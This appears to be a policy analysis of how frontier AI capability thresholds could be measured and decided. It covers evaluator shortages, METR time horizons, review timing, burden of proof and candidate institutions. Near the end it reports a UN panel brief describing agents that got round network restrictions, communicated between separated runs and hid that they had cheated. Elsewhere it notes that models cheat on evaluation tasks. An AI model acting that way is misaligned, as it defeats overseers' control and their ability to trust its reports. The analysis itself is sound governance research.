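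There are also fewer independent opinions than organisations. METR is a partner of AISI, helps the EU's AI Office with methods for assessing loss of control, and works inside Anthropic and OpenAI. METR says at least one government unit uses its testing software. If METR's methods had a serious flaw, several apparently separate findings could be wrong for the same reason.

New funding cannot quickly fix the shortage of evaluators. Accenture could hire experienced people from METR or AISI, but that would not add to the total number of experts. METR has increased the supply by recruiting from PhD programmes and giving permanent jobs to some of its contractors, but those recruits will need time before they can lead an assessment.

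### How long outsiders get with a model

OpenAI's main releases since the summer show how little time there can be.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Known outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | METR published a summary of its evaluation on 26 June |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Up to 27 days, if testing began when OpenAI promised it on 7 August |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About 17 November | AISI ran its hacking tests from 10 to 13 November |

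Four days were enough for AISI because it had already spent five months preparing the network. An evaluator that has to prepare its tests after receiving the model needs much longer.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR runs a standard evaluation. Staff first connect the model to their systems and choose the software that gives it tools. They try it on a small practice set and fix failures unrelated to its ability. Then they run it six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. The runs take a day in theory, but the process takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repair, and several people have to check suspicious successes for cheating.

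If five developers each released a major model every 75 days, there would be about 24 models a year. A team that spent two weeks on each, one at a time, would be busy for 48 weeks with this test alone. METR already skips some models. In May 2026 it had no published estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, and it warned readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. A determining body could not skip models, because a developer might present the lack of a finding as a good result.

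### What changes during a review

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR defines length by how long the task takes a skilled person, so a model with a two-hour horizon may do a two-hour task in minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the horizon of the best models is doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. If that pace continues,

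growth during a review = 2^(days / 110).

The best public models have reached a horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks with checkable answers.

| Period | Growth | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days, the most time the US government gets under Trump's order | 1.2-fold | 33 hours |
| 78 days, METR's assessment of Anthropic | 1.6-fold | 44 hours |
| 90 days, the longer end of Amodei's proposed wait | 1.8-fold | 48 hours |
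| Five months, the time AISI took to prepare Zero Energy | 2.6-fold | about 70 hours |

The model under review does not improve while evaluators study it, so a finding that it can break into hardened networks stays true. But the best available models keep getting better, as do the ones its developer is building next. This matters most for Anthropic's automated-research threshold, which concerns the company's current pace. METR published its view of Anthropic's 15 July models on 5 November, 113 days later, which was long enough for the horizon to double.

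### How far to trust the growth figure

The doubling time is the most robust part of METR's measure. Metavert gives an earlier METR estimate of 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. That range implies that the time horizon grows by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 over 78 days. A separate reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), accounted for uncertainty in how long people need for each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

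The horizons themselves are much less certain. ErnestScribbler found that if METR's human times were wrong by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour estimate could become 12 or 62 hours. A body could therefore use the measure to plan how often to test, but should hesitate to define a threshold in hours.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects to any use of the measure to forecast real work. Naam compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend. If the horizon for real work doubled only once a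 year, it would grow by just 16% during a 78-day review, and slow reviews would be much less of a problem.

This objection is strong for automated research, where much of the work involves choosing a direction and judging unclear results. It is weaker for hacking, which is more like METR's tasks because an attack either gets into the network or does not. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* similarly found that acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically. That acceleration may not extend to other work. A horizon 1.6 times as long does not make a model 1.6 times as dangerous, and none of these figures measures whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

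Progress also comes in jumps. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's estimate of the horizon rose from about five hours to about 12, a 2.4-fold increase. On the current trend, it would have grown 1.6-fold in that time.

### Tests that wear out

A test stops being useful as models approach its ceiling. If a model passes nearly every task, the estimate of its ability depends on the few it fails, and evaluators cannot tell a model slightly above the ceiling from one far above it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explained that this had happened with Opus 4.6. METR's central estimate of the model's time horizon was about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66. If a threshold had been set at 40 hours, this test could not have shown whether the model had crossed it.

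METR had introduced a larger set of tasks only weeks earlier. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that just 31 of those tasks were longer than eight hours, and that METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. By the end of February, METR was calling the set "nearly saturated" and planning longer tasks. In May it warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment, and its full title says that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

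Harder tests are expensive because evaluators must measure how long the tasks take people. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If models' time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow tenfold in a year. An equivalent set would then need 320-hour tasks and could cost over $10 million. Each attempt would take a person eight full working weeks, during which models would improve noticeably.

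Some tasks avoid part of this cost. METR and Epoch AI built MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Evaluators can check the copy by running it, however long the work would take a person. But this method only produces tasks with checkable answers, and models have already completed some that would take people weeks.

Cheating makes long tests even harder to trust. Metavert reports that METR judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. Counting every pass could therefore make it look as if a model had crossed a threshold when it hadn't.

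Experiments on people can also become less reliable as AI becomes more useful. METR used to measure how much AI speeds up programmers by comparing work done with and without it, which is the kind of evidence a body judging automated research would want. In its follow-up study, some programmers refused to take part, or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they did not want to do them without AI. This removed the tasks where AI helped most, so the study probably underestimated the speed-up.

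Once a model passes every task in a test, the test can no longer rule out a higher level of ability. This mainly weakens findings that a threshold has not been crossed, and it is why Anthropic fell back on a staff survey for Opus 4.6.

### A calendar and an emergency meeting

WHO's Emergency Committee can meet at short notice, as it did twice in January 2020. WHO's temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them, so someone has to review the evidence again. At METR's rate, the time horizon of AI models would grow about 1.8-fold in those three months.

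The Bank of England sets interest rates about every six and a half weeks, long enough for growth of about 1.3-fold. It can also act between scheduled meetings, as when it cut rates twice in March 2020 at the start of the pandemic. A body that judges AI thresholds would benefit from both a fixed calendar and the power to call urgent meetings. The calendar would stop developers from avoiding scrutiny by not announcing a model, and urgent meetings would let the body respond to a jump like the one from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

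The Bank can keep its meetings short because its economists work on the evidence all year. An AI panel of eminent experts that met eight times a year without such a staff would mostly review what developers sent it.

### Review that does not wait for a release

METR considers regularly assessing a whole company "much more promising" for judging the risk of misaligned models than assessing one model at its public release. A standing team would know the company's systems, records and unreleased models before a release. But people who spend years inside one company may come to share its assumptions, so an evaluation body should rotate its staff, even though each newcomer would need time to learn.

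Release tests would still be necessary for hacking and biological thresholds. A company can restrict a model used only by its own staff, but after release anyone may try to misuse it. A standing team could build tests in advance and keep some in reserve, which would also reduce the chance that a developer had trained on them.

### Warning levels set early enough

An early-warning level below the threshold gives evaluators time to finish before a model crosses it. The gap has to cover both the time between tests and the length of the review:

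warning level = threshold / 2^((days between tests + days of review) / 110).

Suppose a threshold is set at a horizon of 100 hours, a body tests every 60 days, and a full review takes 78 days. The warning level should then be about 42 hours. Cutting the review to 30 days would raise the warning level to about 57 hours, so faster evaluators would give developers fewer unnecessary warnings.

But a single jump as large as the one between the two Opus models would erase a margin of 2.4-fold, as in the first case. Allowing for a 2.3-fold error in the measured horizons would lower the warning level from 42 hours to 18, which the best public models have already passed. The warning would then always be on, and developers would soon ignore it. Warning levels therefore work better for abilities that evaluators can measure precisely than for the pace of a company's research.

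### Letting AI do the testing

Automation already helps with the routine parts of an evaluation. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag possible cheating, and people review the flagged runs. Software can also run thousands of attempts overnight, which could shorten METR's one-to-two-week evaluations. Much of that time is spent on restarts and repairs.

Designing a good test is harder to automate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to invent new evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. METR now rates the best recent models "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below" a year ago. AI may soon be able to draft evaluations for people to fix.

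A body that relied on AI evaluators would also have to check that they were not making the same mistakes as the model under test, or protecting it. Using an AI evaluator from a different developer would reduce the risk of shared mistakes, but people would still need to repeat a sample of the checks by hand.

### Making developers wait

A required waiting period would give evaluators time that developers now control. The 1.8-fold growth over 90 days probably overstates how far models would advance during a wait that covered every developer, because none of them could use its strongest new model to build the next one.

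When the waiting period starts matters more than how long it is. METR's 78-day assessment would have fitted into a 90-day wait, with 12 days left for the developer to reply, but not into a 60-day wait. If the developer took three weeks to provide records, even 90 days would be too short. In merger reviews, the European Commission can pause its deadline when a company fails to supply information it has requested. An AI law could similarly start the wait only once evaluators had the model and records they needed, which would give the developer a reason to provide them quickly.

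## How could measuring, deciding and acting be divided among several bodies?

Testing a model takes technical skill, deciding whether it has crossed a threshold takes impartiality, and ordering a response takes legal power. Few bodies have all three, so a law could divide the work among several. But each handover takes time and gives someone a chance to stall.

### An unclear result

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model, Kestrel, in 30 days. The law sets a threshold for biological weapons capability, tested on harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills. A model crosses the threshold if beginners who use it have a success rate at least 20 percentage points higher than beginners who have only internet search.

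The developer recruits 60 volunteers. With Kestrel, 12 of 30 succeed, and without it 7 of 30 do. The estimated effect is about 17 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −7 to 40. If every size of effect seemed equally likely beforehand, there is about a 39% chance that Kestrel has crossed the threshold. If the success rates stayed the same, the developer would need about 620 people in each group to bring that chance below 10%.

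### Three ways to handle Kestrel

A legislature could give the decision to an official advised by experts, to an independent agency that does its own testing, or to a private evaluator under public supervision. The table shows possible rules for each option, with days counted from the developer's result.

| | Committee advising an official | Independent agency | Accredited evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
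| Who receives the evidence? | Government AI institute, by day 2 | Agency's own testers, by day 2 | Evaluator chosen by lot, by day 2 |
| Who decides? | Minister, by day 21, after the committee votes on day 14 | Agency's board, by day 35 | Evaluator, by day 30, unless a public body overrules it by day 40 |
| Who can appeal? | Developer, to a court, if the minister broke the rules | Developer, to a specialist tribunal, which can reconsider the evidence | Developer, to the public body and then a court |
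| What happens meanwhile? | No release; the minister can order tighter security | No release; tighter security starts on day 2 | No release; tighter security starts on day 2 |

Under the first design, the government AI institute has 12 days to examine Kestrel, which is not enough time to run another trial with volunteers. The committee therefore has to judge the original trial. It votes seven to five that it cannot rule out a crossing, and publishes the vote. The minister may disagree but must publish the reasons.

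The greatest danger in this design is that nobody acts, as when WHO's leaders delayed convening the Ebola committee in 2014. The committee should therefore be able to meet without an invitation, and its view should take effect if the minister misses the deadline. A government could set up this system fairly quickly because it would need only a committee and a short law. An elected government would also remain responsible for a decision that could lead to job losses or deaths.

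The independent agency has enough time to repeat the trial. This time 11 of 30 volunteers succeed with Kestrel and 8 of 30 without it. Combining both trials reduces the estimated effect to about 13 percentage points and the chance that Kestrel has crossed the threshold to 21%. The agency has more evidence than the committee had, but still cannot say clearly whether the threshold has been crossed.

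A single agency that both tests and decides avoids handovers and can build up experience. But people who spent months designing a test may be slow to admit its flaws. The agency should therefore keep its board separate from its testers and pay outsiders to criticise the evidence before the board votes. If a government or company gained influence over the agency, no other body would have the evidence to correct its decisions.

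Under the third design, the evaluator reports on day 30 that it cannot rule out a crossing. The finding binds the developer unless the public body overrules it within ten days and explains why. An official who wants to help the developer would have to overrule the finding openly, because it stands if the public body does nothing.

However, the same rule would let a mistaken "not crossed" finding stand if the public body did nothing. A law could require two evaluators to agree that a model has not crossed the threshold before clearing it. If each evaluator missed 20% of crossings, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss 4% of them. The benefit would be much smaller if they used the same methods, as today's evaluators often do.

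The AI Evaluator Forum letter supports using several evaluators and letting them explain where they disagree. It also says developers should not own or govern an evaluator, or make any payment that depends on its findings. A common fund would make those conditions easier to enforce. In the United States, a public official might also have to formally adopt each finding.

In all three designs, a regulator should choose the safeguards after the finding, so that the people who judge whether Kestrel has crossed the threshold do not also decide whether to delay its release.

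### Who has to prove what?

All three bodies would declare a crossing if they had to do so whenever the chance was above 10%, but none would if the law required a crossing to be more likely than not. In Kestrel's case, the burden of proof therefore matters more than who decides.

A "rule-out" standard treats a model as having crossed a threshold unless the evidence makes that sufficiently unlikely, while a "proof" standard requires evidence that it has. Under the earlier cut-off formula, treating a model as having crossed once the probability reaches 10% makes sense if a missed crossing is nine times as harmful as a false alarm. Requiring 50% treats the two errors as equally harmful, and requiring 95% treats a false alarm as 19 times as harmful as a missed crossing. A legislature seems to have little reason to choose 95% for a biological weapons threshold.

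Developers have sometimes used the rule-out standard themselves. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model had crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It applied stronger protections anyway because it could not clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It reserved the right to remove the protections if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold. OpenAI made a similar decision that July, when it treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology without definitive evidence that it did.

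OpenAI applied the same standard to Astra's hacking ability in August 2026, acting on suspicion, but it still released the model about a month later (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*).

Anthropic has been less cautious about automated research. In February 2026 it cleared Claude Opus 4.6 although it had difficulty ruling out a crossing, and it relied partly on an additional safeguard. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. Under a standard that required ruling out a crossing, Anthropic's private view in August that its pace of progress had plausibly doubled would have counted as a crossing, three months before it declared one.

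The main advantage of a rule-out standard is that it gives developers a reason to keep good records and grant evaluators the access they need, because missing evidence counts against them. Under a proof standard, a developer can benefit from leaving a question unanswered. Timing is another argument for a rule-out standard. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts, argued in its July 2026 *Preliminary Report* that policymakers who wait for clear evidence may get it only when they can no longer use it.

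The best objection is that small trials would make harmless models look dangerous. With 30 volunteers in each group, a model could pass the 10% rule only if its estimated effect was below about 5 points. About two-thirds of models with a true effect of 10 points, half the threshold, would fail. With 300 volunteers in each group, only about 8% would fail. Larger trials could therefore prevent many false alarms, although small companies might not be able to afford them.

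As tests become too easy, a rule-out standard could also classify every new model as having crossed the threshold, whatever its real ability. Precautionary findings should therefore expire after perhaps three months unless the body renews them. The law could require stronger proof for more severe responses. A 10% chance that a model has crossed the threshold might justify tighter security and filters on biology questions, but a permanent ban should require much stronger evidence.

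### Who should decide on self-improvement at OpenAI?

One critic of OpenAI has proposed that independent bodies, rather than the company, determine whether its models have crossed the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Under the second version of OpenAI's framework, the threshold is crossed if a model can do AI research better than the best human researchers, or if progress runs at five times its earlier pace for several months.

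The critic thinks both conditions would come too late. If "several months" means six, OpenAI could make as much progress as it used to make in two and a half years before the second condition applied. The framework also doesn't define the steps of progress clearly enough for an outsider to measure them. And it allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without comparable protection.

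Self-improvement was also the only one of the framework's tracked risks with no outside evaluator listed in the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model.

Under the simpler rule proposed as a replacement, OpenAI would have to stop when a model's time horizon reached two months, or roughly 320 working hours. The critic chose that length because a good researcher might need about two months, without AI, to write a paper that a leading conference would accept. The best public models have a time horizon of 27 hours. If that keeps growing at the latest rate reported by METR, it would reach two months of work in about 13 months. If today's estimate is off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, it would take between about eight and a half and 17 months.

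An independent body could apply this threshold more consistently than OpenAI's current wording. But measuring it would be expensive, because evaluators would need tasks that take people two months. A model might also complete long programming tasks without being good at choosing research directions. The time horizon would therefore work better as a trigger for an outside investigation than as an automatic order to stop.

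### What 166 experts wanted

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts in autumn 2024 who should set thresholds and who should verify whether a system had exceeded them. Of the 379 people invited from government, business, universities and civil society, 166 took part. Respondents rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

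| Proposal | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set them | −1.43 |
| Accredited third parties should verify crossings | 1.28 |
| State actors should verify crossings | 0.89 |
| Companies should verify crossings | 0.79 |

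Out of 98 statements, respondents agreed most strongly with the one saying that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, scoring it 1.56. Private-sector respondents were less supportive than others of a duty to notify an independent public body after a threshold is crossed, scoring it 0.5 compared with 1.33 from everyone else.

The results support separating the people who write a threshold from those who check it. They give less guidance on who should make the final decision, because a respondent could want companies, governments and accredited evaluators all to verify the same finding. Schuett and colleagues call the results suggestive. Most of the people they invited belonged to an expert network that advises the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The survey also predates METR's work on Anthropic's threshold, which might have changed some answers.

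A broad panel is a good choice for setting thresholds because this means deciding how much danger people should accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a workshop that AISI and the OECD organised, describes the question as "how safe is safe enough?" Participants warned that putting a number on a threshold can hide the value judgments behind it. Choosing 20 percentage points for Kestrel involves such a judgment, and farmers, hospital staff and AI developers might all want different figures. Once the law has fixed the figure, a smaller group of specialists can apply it.

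### Could the determining body be international?

A dangerous model could harm people far from the country that built it, so an international body is appealing. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Any state may read the panel's work, but members do not take instructions from states. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer.

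The panel's mandate is too narrow for it to decide whether a threshold has been crossed. The panel synthesises existing research in an annual report that must be "non-prescriptive", and it may add shorter briefs. It does not cover military AI and has no power to test a model or demand a company's records.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. It deals with the break-in at Hugging Face and draws on disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research. It describes how OpenAI's agents got round network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and tried to hide that they had cheated. The panel concluded that stopping these agents did not show that people would keep control of more capable ones. It offered options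 instead of recommendations.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can publish without UN approval, according to its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). That gives it more freedom than many national bodies have. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* says that four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. It also says that the resolution did not explain how the panel would settle its own rules, and that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

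*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) criticised the brief for presenting a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem with the model. The paper is right that OpenAI's responsibility does not depend on whether its agents had goals of their own. But a body that determines whether a capability threshold has been crossed would still need to know what the agents could do, whoever was to blame.

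### Models that governments will not share

The United States opposes even this limited panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records a vote of 117 to 2 to appoint the members, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and, according to the Inquirer, said the country would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. A government that objects to a panel of advisers is very unlikely to give an international inspector its companies' strongest models.

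Government AI institutes have a smaller forum, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. China is not a member. The network later dropped "safety" from its name and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

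The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers tests that software can grade. It excludes human trials like the one on Kestrel and the interpretation of results, so two members could follow it perfectly and still disagree about whether Kestrel had crossed the threshold.

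Common methods would let one country check another's work. But the network's members have national interests to defend. NIST (2026), for example, wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

Rival states have strong reasons to withhold models from inspectors, who could leak technical secrets. A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could also delay one country's companies while another's carried on. A treaty might not bind all states equally. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, checks nuclear material in most countries, but the five recognised nuclear-weapon states do not have to open their weapons programmes to it. An AI treaty with a similar exemption could miss the models that matter most.

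An international body could test open-weight models without anyone's permission. For closed models, each country could decide for itself whether a threshold had been crossed and send the others a summary of its tests, its confidence and any access it lacked. The other countries could not verify everything in the summary, but they would know what to ask about. Two governments that trusted each other enough could also exchange a few evaluators between their national testing teams.

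### Scoring the candidates

Some recent reports give reasons to lower the scores of existing bodies. *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (NetNewsLedger, 2026) reported in November that the American testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) confirmed in August that the White House's framework would remain voluntary. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) found many doubts about private evaluators' independence and the state of their science.

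The scores below run from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong) and are judgments about each body as of early December 2026. The last two rows describe bodies that legislatures could create. Adding up the scores in a row would be misleading, because expertise cannot make up for a lack of access or authority.

| Candidate | Access | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 5: has the model and all records | 5: knows the model best, though its tests can miss abilities | 1: may lose sales by declaring a crossing | 5: OpenAI reached its first finding on Astra overnight | 3: state laws leave it the decision, under its own framework |
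| AISI | 3: has tested unreleased models, with consent | 4: strong on hacking, with help from the NCSC | 3: takes no fees from developers, but ministers can redirect it | 4: tested Astra in four days, after long preparation | 1: no statute gives it power to decide |
| CAISI | 3: has agreements with five developers, all voluntary | 3: can work with intelligence agencies, but lacks a permanent leader | 1: takes direction from the Commerce Secretary | 2: has stopped publishing reports | 1: no statute gives it power to decide |
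| NSA director | 2: gets up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | 4: knows how real attackers work, but covers only hacking | 1: the president can dismiss the director | 3: has a short testing period, but no public record | 2: can make a finding that binds nobody |
| METR | 4: works inside Anthropic, which can end the arrangement | 4: leads on automated research, with a small staff | 3: refuses developers' fees but accepts free computing | 2: took 78 days to assess Anthropic's research | 1: developers may ignore its conclusions |
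| European Commission | 4: can demand weights and employee-level access | 3: can call on a panel of 60 experts, but is still building its own team | 3: needs no money from developers, but has trade interests | 2: was still assessing replies about escaped agents two months after asking | 4: can order safeguards and fine companies, under one broad threshold |
| UN scientific panel | 1: relies on research and disclosures by others | 4: has 40 experts from many fields, but no testing laboratory | 4: needs no UN approval, though four members work for technology companies | 2: issues annual reports and occasional briefs | 1: can only advise |
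| New US federal agency | 4: a law could require developers to open their records | 2: would have to recruit from a small field | 2: the president could dismiss its leaders | 3: permanent staff could prepare tests in advance | 5: could make binding findings |
| New California board | 3: could demand records, but lacks classified knowledge | 2: would compete for the same few specialists | 4: the state could protect members from dismissal | 3: permanent staff could prepare tests in advance | 3: developers would probably challenge its powers in court |
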